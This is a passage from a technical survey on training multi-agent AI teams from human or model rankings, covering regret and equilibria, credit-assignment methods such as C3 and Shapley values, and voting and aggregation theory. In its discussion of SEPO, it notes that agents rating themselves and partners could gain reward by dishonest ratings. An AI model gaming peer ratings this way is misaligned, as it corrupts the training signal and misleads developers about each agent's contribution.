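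DREE can do badly when the options' average rewards are very close, so the paper provides a second algorithm, R-LPE, whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds if rewards have normally distributed noise. The proven bound has such large constants that, with two options whose average rewards differ by at most 1, it is not useful until about 500 billion rounds. The paper also proves that no algorithm can have the best guarantee in both respects.

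Adding a score may not solve the problem if the score covers several options together. In *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (2026), the learner chooses a set of options, then sees a score for the set and which option won. If the goal is to maximise the winner's expected reward, any learner can lose at least *T*/444 over *T* rounds, even when the rewards are fixed in advance. A traveller who books only the top plan has a similar goal.

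### From low regret to equilibrium

When several agents learn at once, low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the agents' joint actions in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others continued as before. If π is the distribution and $U_i$ is agent *i*'s utility, the condition for every agent and every fixed action $a_i'$ is

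$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[U_i(a_i,a_{-i})]\geq \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[U_i(a_i',a_{-i})]$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Regret measures the same possible gain, so if every agent's average regret is at most 0.05, average joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.05. This is weaker than the Nash equilibrium claimed for ALIGN, because the agents' actions may be correlated.

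Such an equilibrium can be poor even if the agents' payoffs are identical to the principal's. Suppose one agent books a traveller's flight and another books the hotel, each for Friday or Saturday. The traveller and both agents get 1 if both bookings are for Saturday, 0.5 if both are for Friday, and 0 if the dates don't match. If both agents always choose Friday, neither can gain by switching alone, so both have zero regret, but the traveller gets 0.5 instead of 1.

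In another coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents choose Friday together half the time and Saturday together the other half. Each then gets 0.75 on average. An agent that always chose Saturday instead would get only 0.5, and one that always chose Friday would get 0.25. Low regret doesn't determine which of these equilibria the agents reach.

Learning in a group can make it easier to satisfy the condition that utilities change slowly. If every agent adjusts its strategy gradually, the other agents' utilities also change gradually. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that their algorithms approach a coarse correlated equilibrium when the temperature is constant. They assume that the underlying payoffs stay fixed, so the proof wouldn't cover a sudden change in preferences, such as a traveller deciding they want a beach holiday.

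Their feedback also differs from ALIGN's because each agent receives a ranking of its own possible actions, given what the others do, while ALIGN's principal ranks different agents' submissions against one another. An agent can't tell from ALIGN's ranking how its other candidates would have done, so the equilibrium guarantee doesn't transfer directly to competitions for rank.

Agents can sometimes reach an equilibrium using only error-free rankings. When the feedback ranks every action by its average payoff so far, the top-ranked action is the best response to what the other agents have done. If every agent plays its top-ranked action each round, they are following fictitious play, which converges to an equilibrium in some games. Liu and colleagues point out that it can converge even though it doesn't guarantee low regret against an arbitrary environment.

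### Routing questions to language models

Liu and colleagues also tested partial feedback on averages by simulating a router that chooses whether Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B should answer a user. In each round, they drew a prompt from HH-RLHF along with the models' replies. A reward model scored the replies, and these scores determined the simulated rankings. The router then adjusted how often it proposed each model.

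Average regret fell over time at the temperatures and numbers of proposed replies that the researchers tried. They plot these results but don't tabulate the final values. The router approached the performance of always using the best single model, but they didn't test whether it could learn to send creative writing to one model and coding to another. The models themselves didn't learn, so the results are evidence about choosing among agents rather than about agents learning to work together.

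The conditions also favoured the algorithm. The rankings were simulated rather than made by people, and they came from the kind of process the algorithm assumes. Prompts came at random from one dataset, so the experiment didn't include the lasting shifts in a user's preferences that motivated it.

Further simulations tested changing utilities and randomly generated two-player games, with ten actions per player, temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, and ten random seeds per setting. Average regret fell even when utilities varied faster than the theory allows for partial feedback on averages, and play in the games moved towards a coarse correlated equilibrium. The researchers reported the settings that gave the best final results, but someone running a real service wouldn't know those settings in advance.

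These simulations ran for ten million rounds, and the windows used to estimate utilities contained at least 50,000 rankings. Someone who ranked one set of answers a minute for eight hours a day would take 104 days to fill the smallest window and 57 years to finish a run. A service could combine rankings from many users, but those users may not all want the same thing.

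## Can a ranking of the team's result teach each of its members?

In the router simulation, each reply came from one model, so credit assignment was easy. It is harder when a planner, a coder and a reviewer write a program together and the principal prefers run 1 to run 2. If all three behaved differently in the two runs, the coder may have done well enough in run 1 to make up for a worse plan. Rewarding all three for run 1 would then also reinforce the worse plan.

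Changing one agent at a time can show which changes helped. Suppose a team has three agents, each with an old and a new version. Developers could run the old team once, then run it three more times, each time replacing a different agent with its new version. If the agents' contributions add up, comparing each of these results with the old team's shows which new versions to keep. A team of *n* agents then needs *n* + 1 runs, or 4 for three agents and 11 for ten. If each agent's contribution can depend in any way on which versions of the others are used, developers may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

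For example, the new planner might write in a notation that only the new coder can read. Replacing just one of them would ruin the program even though replacing both would improve it, so developers who tried one change at a time would reject both.

Changing one agent at a time also makes it harder for the principal to pick the better result, because the results differ less. Suppose a team has three agents, and each new version adds 0.5 to the result's hidden score. In the Bradley-Terry model at a temperature of 1, the principal prefers the all-new team to the old one 82 percent of the time, and the majority of five independent comparisons is right about 95 percent of the time. With only one new agent, the principal prefers the better team 62 percent of the time, and it takes more than 40 comparisons for the majority to be as reliable.

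### Why good examples are not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) began the theory of learning from preferences with several agents in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ask what a fixed set of comparisons must contain for a learner to find a Nash equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that a single agent can learn from data that cover only the best behaviour, provided the learner is cautious about what they don't cover. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with several agents, data that cover only the equilibrium are not enough, even for a cautious learner.

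Their proof uses two small games, which also describe two agents competing to sell a traveller a plan. Each agent can write a short plan or a long one. The table gives agent 1's chance of winning:

| Agent 1's plan | Agent 2's plan | Traveller prefers short plans | Traveller prefers long plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 50% | 50% |
| Long | Long | 50% | 50% |
| Short | Long | 100% | 0% |
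| Long | Short | 0% | 100% |

In equilibrium, both agents write the kind of plan the traveller prefers, short or long. Suppose the data contain only contests between two short plans or between two long ones. The data then include the equilibrium of both games but look identical in both, so the learner can't use them to distinguish the games.

The Nash gap measures how far a set of strategies π is from equilibrium by adding up what each agent could gain by switching alone:

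$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi)=\sum_i\left[\max_{\pi_i'}U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-U_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here $U_i$ is agent *i*'s expected reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' strategies. The gap is at least 0.5 in one of the two games whatever strategies the learner chooses, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

A few contests between a short plan and a long one would settle the matter. Unilateral coverage is based on this idea. It requires the data to include the equilibrium behaviour and cases where one agent at a time departs from it. Zhang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium from such data. For every candidate set of strategies, the algorithm makes a low estimate of what each agent earns and a high estimate of what that agent could earn by switching. It then chooses the set with the smallest total difference between these estimates.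 This takes too much computation to be practical, so their experiments use a simpler method.

For three agents with two versions each, unilateral coverage requires the same four combinations as changing one agent at a time. With ten versions each, it requires only 28 of the 1,000 combinations. However, developers need some idea of where the equilibrium is before they collect the data.

The equilibrium may also be a poor one, like the two Friday bookings. If changing either the old planner or the old coder alone would ruin the program, data with unilateral coverage would show that neither should change alone, but might never include the better team in which both change. The theory assumes a separate comparison for each agent, based on that agent's own reward, so it doesn't explain how to divide one verdict on a joint result among the agents.

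### What happened in the experiments

Neither people nor language models took part in the experiments. The agents were neural networks that learned to play four simple games, and the preferences came from applying the Bradley-Terry model to the scores of their runs. Zhang and colleagues first trained expert agents and kept partly trained copies as rookies. They then mixed runs from four kinds of team in different proportions. The last two columns give the average return, where higher is better:

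| Dataset | Experts | Experts with one rookie | Rookies | Random agents | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 238.9 | −18.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | −29.0 |

In Overcooked, two agents move around a grid and handle objects together. The Mix-Expert and Mix-Unilateral datasets each contain 960 runs and differ in only a quarter of them. Replacing the expert-team runs in that quarter of Mix-Expert with runs by an expert and a rookie, as in Mix-Unilateral, raised the return from 35 to 222. This is the clearest support for the theory, although results varied widely between training runs for both datasets. A second learning algorithm gave a similar pattern. A third barely learned the game, scoring 17 with diversified data and 0 with the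 other three datasets.

The other games support the theory less clearly. In Reference, each agent knows only its partner's target, so the two have to communicate. Expert data alone did badly there, but adding random runs was enough to fix this, and runs with one rookie didn't help further. In Spread, where agents divide up landmarks and avoid collisions, all four datasets gave about the same return. Tag, in which predators chase faster prey, requires precise movement, and the share of expert runs mattered more there than diversity.

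Expert-only data probably fail partly because they contain too few clear differences between runs for the reward model to learn from. In Reference, a reward model trained only on expert data gave almost the same score throughout a run. Runs by random agents are obviously worse than expert runs, so including them makes it easier for the model to learn what separates a good run from a bad one.

Even with diverse data, the agents needed a penalty for actions that were rare in the dataset. Without it, their return in Overcooked was 0. The simulated principal made random Bradley-Terry errors, but none of the comparisons had been corrupted.

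### Ranking each agent's action separately

Applying this to language models is difficult because each action is a whole message, so developers can sample alternatives but can't list them all. Methods for teams are also still rare. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment for language models up to July 2026, and only four of its 56 core methods are multi-agent.

A judge model can rank each agent's actions separately, which avoids having to divide a joint verdict among the agents. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called LCA. The judge reads a description of the team's goal and compares the situation before and after an agent's action, reviewing that agent and treating the others as its teammates. If the coder fixes a bug while the planner deletes a necessary step, the judge can prefer the later situation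 when reviewing the coder and the earlier one when reviewing the planner. A single comparison of the two situations would mix these effects.

LCA then uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a scoring model for each agent on the judge's rankings. The agent's reward is the score after its action minus the score before. If the judge often contradicts itself about a pair, the two scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero. This protects the agents from noise, but a judge that consistently prefers the wrong action would still lead to a strong, misleading reward.

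The judge also has to assume that the teammates will act as well as possible. In one test environment, where two agents must each press a different switch, this assumption stops them from repeatedly changing plans in response to each other. The assumption may be less suitable when a planner works with a weak coder. The best plan might then be a simple one that the coder can manage, but the judge would prefer one written for an ideal coder.

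Lin and colleagues report faster learning and higher returns than with standard methods, even when smaller and less accurate language models did the ranking. However, the language models served only as judges, and the agents that learned were ordinary reinforcement-learning agents in grid worlds and a game called pistonball. Situations in these environments are easy to describe, whereas a judge of a software team would have to assess whole messages and code. The amount of ranking required also grows with the number of agents and actions, and ranking each pair several times multiplies it.

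### Removing one agent

Another approach is to run the team without one agent and see whether the result gets worse. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this with a thinker that writes out its reasoning and a solver that gives the final answer. The method, CCPO, compares the team's answer with the solver's answer to the same question without help. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the thinker's credit is:

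- 1 if only the team is right
- 0 if both are right or both are wrong
- −1 if only the solver working alone is right

With a shared reward, a useless thinker would still earn a reward of 1 whenever the solver succeeded. CCPO can't assess the solver by removing it, because that would leave no final answer. Instead, CCPO gives the solver a reward that combines the team's result with the solver's own result when working alone.

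The training signal in these experiments comes from a program that checks mathematics answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with each of four models. The sampling error on each score is about 2 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. On AMC23, which has only 40 questions, CCPO ranged from 12.5 points worse to 15 points better. With another training algorithm, CCPO did better than a shared reward in four of ten comparisons, worse in three and the same in three.

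Li and colleagues trained each system only once, and CCPO used extra computation for the runs without the thinker. There was also little credit to divide, because removing the thinker after training lowered accuracy on MATH500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points for the three models they tested.

The same paper tests SEPO, a method that needs fewer resources, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. These ratings adjust each agent's reward slightly, but the reward still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. The results were again mixed. The ratings may also give agents a reason to be dishonest. When the team succeeds, an agent earns more reward by rating itself highly and its partner poorly, and when the team fails, it earns more by rating itself poorly and its partner highly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit the ratings.

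### Replacing one message

Removing an agent shows what its presence was worth, but training needs to know whether one message was better than another that the same agent could have written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure this directly with a method called C3:

1. The team completes a run and records everything the agents read and write.
2. At one point in the run, the acting agent writes several alternative messages.
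3. The system returns to that point, inserts one alternative and lets the rest of the team finish. It does the same for the others, sometimes several times each.
4. Each alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

If $\hat Q_j$ is the average result after alternative *j*, and all *m* alternatives get the same number of continuations, the credit is

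$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

Suppose a planner writes four plans, and the coder and reviewer finish the program four times from each. The first plan leads to a working program all four times, the second three times, the third twice and the fourth once. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three, so the best plan gets 1 − (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 and the worst gets −0.5. The coder and reviewer would get credit in the same way, by comparing their own messages with alternatives.

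Chen and colleagues tested C3 by comparing its rankings of alternatives with reference rankings based on 16 new continuations per alternative. With four continuations, C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two independent reference rankings correlated at 0.73, so there was little room for C3 to do better. A critic model, which predicts each message's value without continuing the run, reached only 0.29 after training on the same data. Two or four times as much training data didn't close the gap.

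C3 is much less reliable in some longer workflows. The researchers divided the continuations for each alternative into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The table shows the results for the first message of each workflow. Signal is the variance in how good the alternatives really are, and noise is the random variance in an average of four continuations:

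| Workflow | Signal | Noise | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 4 turns | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| 4 agents, two in parallel | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out cases where either half showed no difference between the alternatives, which was about a third of cases for the two-agent chain. The decline occurred mainly because the first message made less difference to the final answer in the longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, each half would need roughly 120 continuations per alternative, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain's reliability.

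Averaged over five training runs, a two-agent team built from Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, reached 82.8 percent on MATH500 when trained with C3. MAGRPO, which gives every agent the same score for a run, reached 74.5 percent, and MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 69.3 percent. C3 and MAGRPO tied on GSM8K, where accuracy was already above 90 percent. When the agents could write up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 512, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, averaged over a partly different set of tests, but that comparison used only one trained model per method.

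C3 reduced the computation needed to rerun the team by reusing plans. For each problem, it generated two plans and four solutions to each, or ten messages in total. Eight separate runs would have required 16 messages. In the setting with longer messages, C3 used 37 percent fewer tokens in training than MAPPO.

All these findings depend on checking answers automatically. The main experiment made five passes over 7,500 problems, with eight results to check per problem in each pass, for a total of 300,000 verdicts. A person giving one verdict a minute for eight hours a day would need 625 days.

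Random human errors would also weaken the signal by adding noise and shrinking the apparent differences between messages. If a person misjudged 16 percent of answers at random, the expected agreement between halves in the two-agent chain would fall from 0.63 to about 0.29. A constant bias might not reduce the agreement, but it would give credit to the wrong messages.

### Shapley values

Unlike these methods, the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a team's total score into shares that always add up to the total. An agent's share is the average amount by which it improves the result when it joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join. Removing agents can give credits that add up to more than the whole result, because several agents may each be necessary for it.

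If *v*(*S*) is the score of a team containing only the agents in *S*, the Shapley value of agent *i* in a team of *n* is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\bigl(v(B_i^{\sigma}\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^{\sigma})\bigr)$$

The sum covers all *n*! orders σ in which the agents can join, and $B_i^{\sigma}$ is the set of agents that join before agent *i*.

Suppose a coder alone scores 0.4, a planner and coder score 0.7, a coder and reviewer score 0.6, and all three score 1. Any team without a coder scores 0. The two ways of giving credit lead to quite different results:

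| Agent | Loss if removed from the full team | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Planner | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Reviewer | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.0 (before rounding) |

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose but do not test a way of using Shapley values to train language-model teams. To find the team's score without a given agent, they would replay the recorded run up to that agent's first turn. The other agents would then write new messages, with an empty or standard reply in place of the missing agent's messages. A judge model would label each of an agent's messages as supporting or opposing the agent's overall contribution, so that the agent's credit could be divided among its messages.

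An exact calculation of each agent's credit requires a score for every possible team, up to 1,024 combinations for ten agents. The scores must be numerical because a ranking doesn't show how much better one team's work is than another's. Suppose the principal prefers the work of the planner and coder to that of the coder and reviewer, but prefers the reviewer alone to the planner alone. The planner deserves more credit than the reviewer only if the difference between the two pairs is larger than the difference between the two agents working alone.

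The methods differ mainly in what they change and where their signal comes from:

| Method | What changes | Signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | Nothing; a judge reviews each agent | Judge model's rankings | A comparison for each agent and action |
| CCPO | One agent is missing | Checkable answer | Extra runs without that agent |
| C3 | One message is different | Checkable answer | New continuations for each alternative |
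| Shapley values | Every possible team takes part | Numerical score | Up to 2ⁿ combinations |

None of them relies on human rankings. A principal could compare the results of C3's continuations, but that would require many more rankings than choosing between two finished programs.

### Who is responsible when a team fails?

People often want to know which agent caused a failure even when they don't plan to retrain the team. The critic's poor result suggests that judging a message without continuing the run is unreliable. Runs can also be too long for most principals to check closely. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

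OmegaPRM, a 2024 method for single models that Yang and colleagues discuss, looks for the first mistake by binary search. It repeatedly halves the part of the run where the mistake could be, so 64 steps would need about six checks. It then treats every step after the mistake as wrong. In a team, this could punish a reviewer who noticed the coder's mistake and nearly fixed it. Yang and colleagues would instead penalise the harmful message and reward attempts to repair the damage, but they haven't tested this part of their proposal either.

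The agent that made the first visible mistake may not be the one to retrain. Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from missing information and from reasonable attempts to find something out. For example, if the planner didn't specify which version of a software library to use, the coder might make a sensible choice that breaks the program. The planner would then be the agent to retrain.

Sometimes it's impossible to tell from the log whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with a simple model. Suppose a reviewer runs an extra test on half of all programs, for a reason that isn't in the log, and every program works. The tested programs may have failed without the test. Or the test may have made no difference to them, but would have broken the others. The logs would be the same in either case.

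Developers could distinguish the two explanations by running the same programs with and without the test, but only if they can restore everything that affected the original result. C3, which has the same requirement, works for mathematics teams whose agents read only recorded text. The results of an agent that books hotels also depend on prices and availability, which may have changed before developers repeat the run.

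## What if the people who rank want different things?

Deciding which agent to retrain assumes that people agree on whether the team failed. But several people may share one result, and each may rank perfectly by their own values while the group has no single order. Suppose three friends travel to Lisbon together, and none of them ever misjudges a plan:

| Friend | Cares most about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
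| 1 | The hotel | B, A, C |
| 2 | The price | A, C, B |
| 3 | The day at the coast | C, B, A |

Two of the three friends prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B. Whichever plan they book, two of them would have preferred the same other plan. A single traveller or a judge model can also produce a cycle, but asking for a full ranking would remove it. The friends have each given a full ranking, and the cycle appears only when someone combines them.

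As with a single traveller's cycle, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three plans the same score because each wins half of its votes. The model predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair, although one plan in each pair wins 67 percent of the votes. Asking 3,000 people with the same mix of rankings wouldn't narrow the gap. People choosing at random would also produce three equal scores, so we can't tell from the scores whether a group has no preferences or strong, conflicting ones.

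Duplicate plans can also change which plan wins. Suppose an agent submits a near-copy of plan C, and the votes between the two copies split evenly. Plan A now beats two versions of C and loses only to B, so it wins 56 percent of its votes, compared with 50 percent for each C and 44 percent for B. A takes first place although nobody has changed their mind. Agents running the same model could easily submit such duplicates.

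### What does Arrow's theorem rule out?

A better formula can't fully solve this problem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem (1951) concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
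- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking, as the friends' cycle shows. Bradley-Terry scores always produce a ranking but break the second condition, because adding the copy of C moved A above B.

The theorem doesn't imply that most groups have cycles. If three people each picked one of the six possible orders at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 percent. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between only two plans, or to rules that don't return a single complete ranking. Nor does it apply to rules that use how much each person would gain, although someone would then have to compare one friend's gain with another's.

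### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each plan a probability, chosen so that no rival plan would beat the lottery's pick on average. If $p_i$ is the probability of plan *i* and $P(i\succ j)$ is the share of people who prefer *i* to *j*, then for every rival *j*

$$\sum_i p_i\,P(i\succ j)\geq\frac{1}{2}$$

where a plan splits the votes evenly with itself. The friends' lottery gives each plan a probability of one third. Against plan A, a draw of B wins two-thirds of the votes, a draw of A wins half, and a draw of C wins one third, which averages exactly half. The same is true against B and C. A copy of C would only divide C's third between the two versions. If one plan beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

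The friends still end up with one plan that two of them would swap for another, and the lottery can change abruptly with the mix of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer Model 1 to both others and Model 2 to Model 3, each time by 80 percent to 20. Spanish speakers have the same preferences by the same margins, except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1, which creates a cycle.

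If 51 percent of the users speak English, Model 1 beats both other models overall and the lottery always picks it. If 49 percent do, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1, and the lottery picks each of them about half the time. English speakers then get Model 3, their least favourite, in about half the draws.

Robust lotteries, which the same paper introduces, maximise the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixes of users. A setting of 0 allows only the observed mix, while a setting of 1 allows any mix, including one group alone. The table gives the lottery's lowest win rate against any single model in each group:

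| Lottery | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 51% English: always Model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Ordinary, 49% English: about half Model 1, half Model 3 | 35% | 35% |
| Robust, setting of 1: two-thirds Model 1, one third Model 2 | 40% | 40% |

Compared with always using Model 1, the robust lottery doubles the guarantee for Spanish speakers and costs English speakers 10 points.

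Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes from 2025 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary lottery selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models. On held-out votes, the worst-served group's win rate rose and the best-served group's fell modestly. The gap between win rates on the original and held-out votes shrank from about 6 points to 2.

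The evidence that these groups want different things is weaker. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two random votes came from languages with opposite majorities 42 to 47 percent of the time. But these pairs are the most extreme of 253, and the most disputed one has only 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian votes, so some of the reversals may be noise. A model that writes poor Polish will also tend to lose in Polish, even if Polish and English speakers want the same thing.

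The method can protect only groups identified in the data, and someone has to decide how much to protect them. With this many votes, the paper's formula gives a setting of only about 0.02 to allow for sampling error in the groups' shares, so choosing 1 is a decision about fairness rather than a statistical precaution.

### Leaving disputed pairs unordered

Another response is to rank only where people largely agree. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort options into tiers and compare only options in different tiers. The user first chooses the largest share of people that any comparison may overrule, which must be below half. The method then has three steps:

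1. Draw an arrow from X to Y if placing Y above X would overrule more than that share.
2. Put two options in the same tier if the arrows lead from each to the other.
3. Order the tiers so that all arrows between them point downwards.

The friends' arrows form a circle at every permitted setting, so the method puts plans A, B and C in the same tier. If an agent adds a plan D that everyone ranks last, the method puts D below the other three without overruling anyone. The friends can then drop D and discuss the other plans.

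Each stated comparison is guaranteed to overrule no more than the chosen share of people. If the user treats missing answers as ties, later answers can't reverse a comparison. If a majority prefers one option to every other, some setting will put that option alone at the top.

In tests on five datasets, the method produced a complete order for only one, in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. To do so, it had to allow comparisons that overruled up to 48 percent of people. For 175 computer-science departments, it left 96 percent of pairs unordered even at the most permissive setting.

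Kadekodi and colleagues also dropped or reversed 10 percent of the answers. This never reversed a comparison made by the selective ranking, but it reversed up to 46 percent of one standard method's pairs on a dataset of law schools. The selective ranking ordered 96 percent of the law-school pairs, so making few comparisons doesn't explain its stability there.

The researchers then used the method to combine five people's judgments of whether chatbot conversations were toxic. The combined labels had an error rate of 28 percent against those five people's own labels, compared with 38 percent for a majority vote. A model trained on these labels had an error rate of 39.9 percent on 118 other people, compared with 44.5 percent for a method that counts pairwise wins. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model still predicted individuals poorly. With only five people in the training group, the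 result may depend on who they were.

When each person has compared only a few options, as is common where comparisons are expensive, the method may put everything in one tier. The agents learn nothing from pairs within the same tier.

### When people misreport what they want

Lotteries and tiers both take the rankings as honest, but a friend who knows how the system combines them may do better by lying. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that also fits two friends on a trip. Friend 1 cares only about food and friend 2 only about museums. The system estimates each person's values from their comparisons and books the plan with the higher total:

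| | Mixed plan | Food plan |
|---|---|---|
| True value to friend 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to friend 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Friend 1's value when pretending to dislike museums | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If friend 1 answers as someone who dislikes museums would, friend 1 gains 0.25 and friend 2 loses 0.5. In a more extreme example, one dishonest person destroys almost all the value for the group.

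Under a strategyproof method, nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* people, any such method can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule that picks a winner without chance must either always follow one fixed person or limit itself to two fixed options. Suppose the rule always follows friend 1, whose favourite plan is worth 1 to her and nothing to the two others. If another plan is worth almost 1 to all three, the rule achieves a total of 1 when nearly 3 was possible.

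The paper therefore proposes a method that limits the gain from lying without removing it:

1. Estimate how much each person values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across people for each feature.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three friends value museums at −1, 0.2 and 1, the median is 0.2, and it stays there if the third friend claims 10. The average would rise from 0.07 to 3.07.

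The largest possible gain from lying halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons. But part of the bound on the group's loss grows with the number of people, so when the group doubles, each person must also make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. These results are theoretical and assume that the system can adjust every feature independently. The two friends' plans break this assumption because more food means fewer museums.

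The proof that the method approaches the best result as the group grows also assumes that the median approaches the average. This can fail when tastes are skewed. Suppose 60 percent of people mildly dislike museums (−0.1) and 40 percent love them (+1). The average is +0.34, so including museums benefits the group. But the median is −0.1, so the method leaves museums out no matter how many people answer.

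### When the agents vote

Developers can also let the agents vote on one another's answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared voting, consensus and a judge agent as ways to end a discussion. Consensus worked better on questions that test knowledge, while voting and the judge worked better on logic problems. The agents were Llama 3 models, which are now old. The tasks also had correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show which protocol best reflects what users want.

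Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, compared votes among agents with human preferences more directly. Six models from 2024 ranked anonymous answers to the same questions, including their own. The researchers combined the rankings in several ways and compared the results with the models' order in Chatbot Arena. On general questions, the average correlations were:

| Ranking | Correlation with human order |
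|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.313 |
| Kemeny-Young: the order with the least total pairwise disagreement | 0.367 |
| Instant-runoff: repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places | −0.151 |

Combining the rankings therefore helped a little with Kemeny-Young and did considerable harm with instant-runoff. Instant-runoff may have done badly partly because first places carry little information when six models vote on six answers, especially if models favour their own. Even with Kemeny-Young, the correlation was about −0.21 or lower on a quarter of the questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best model overall doesn't write the best answer every time. But Gao and colleagues found that agreement was strongest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing, where users' tastes matter more.

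Agents can also combine their preferences without a formal vote, by repeatedly adjusting to one another's answers. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, shows that the result depends on details of how they adjust. In his example, one agent prefers answer X to answer Y by 6 points, and two others prefer Y by 1 point. The first agent has 25 percent of the influence (long-run share of the network's attention), and the others have 37.5 percent each. In every round, each agent moves towards answers it prefers while staying close to a blend of the answers it and its neighbours currently favour.

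If the agents measure quality against a fixed standard, the size of each preference counts. X gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and Y gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three settle on X. If they measure it against one another's current answers, only the chance of winning a comparison counts. The first agent prefers X almost every time, about 0.5 above an even chance, and the others prefer Y 73 percent of the time, or 0.23 above. X now gets 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and Y gets 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so they settle on Y. If the first agent never updates and the other two keep learning from it, they end up choosing X 71 percent of the time, although both prefer Y.

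Vojnović also aligned three language models to three different attributes of a dataset with human ratings. The models settled on the answer that the theory predicts for a fixed standard, whether one model had extra weight because the others attended to it more or because it could move further from the blend in each round. The experiment illustrates the theory in one case and doesn't show how often it holds.

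A vote among agents is a poor measure of what users want when the votes aren't weighted by how many users share each agent's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers want cheap plans and 40 want comfort, but two of the three agents learned from people who want comfort. The agents will choose comfort by two votes to one, even if each represents its own travellers perfectly. Adding five copies of one of the comfort agents would make the vote seven to one without consulting another traveller.

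## How much error in the rankings can training absorb?

Training can absorb some mistakes in the rankings because correct verdicts on many pairs of travel plans can outweigh a mistaken verdict on one. How much error it can absorb depends on how common the mistakes are and whether they follow a pattern. Similarly, a vote among five people can correct one person's mistake if their mistakes are independent, but a vote among five copies of one agent can't, because all five vote the same way.

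### What random reversals cost

Suppose a traveller prefers plan B to plan A with probability ½ + *d*, but accidentally reports the opposite preference with probability *p*. The reports then favour B with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12+d\right)(1-p)+\left(\tfrac12-d\right)p=\tfrac12+(1-2p)\,d$$

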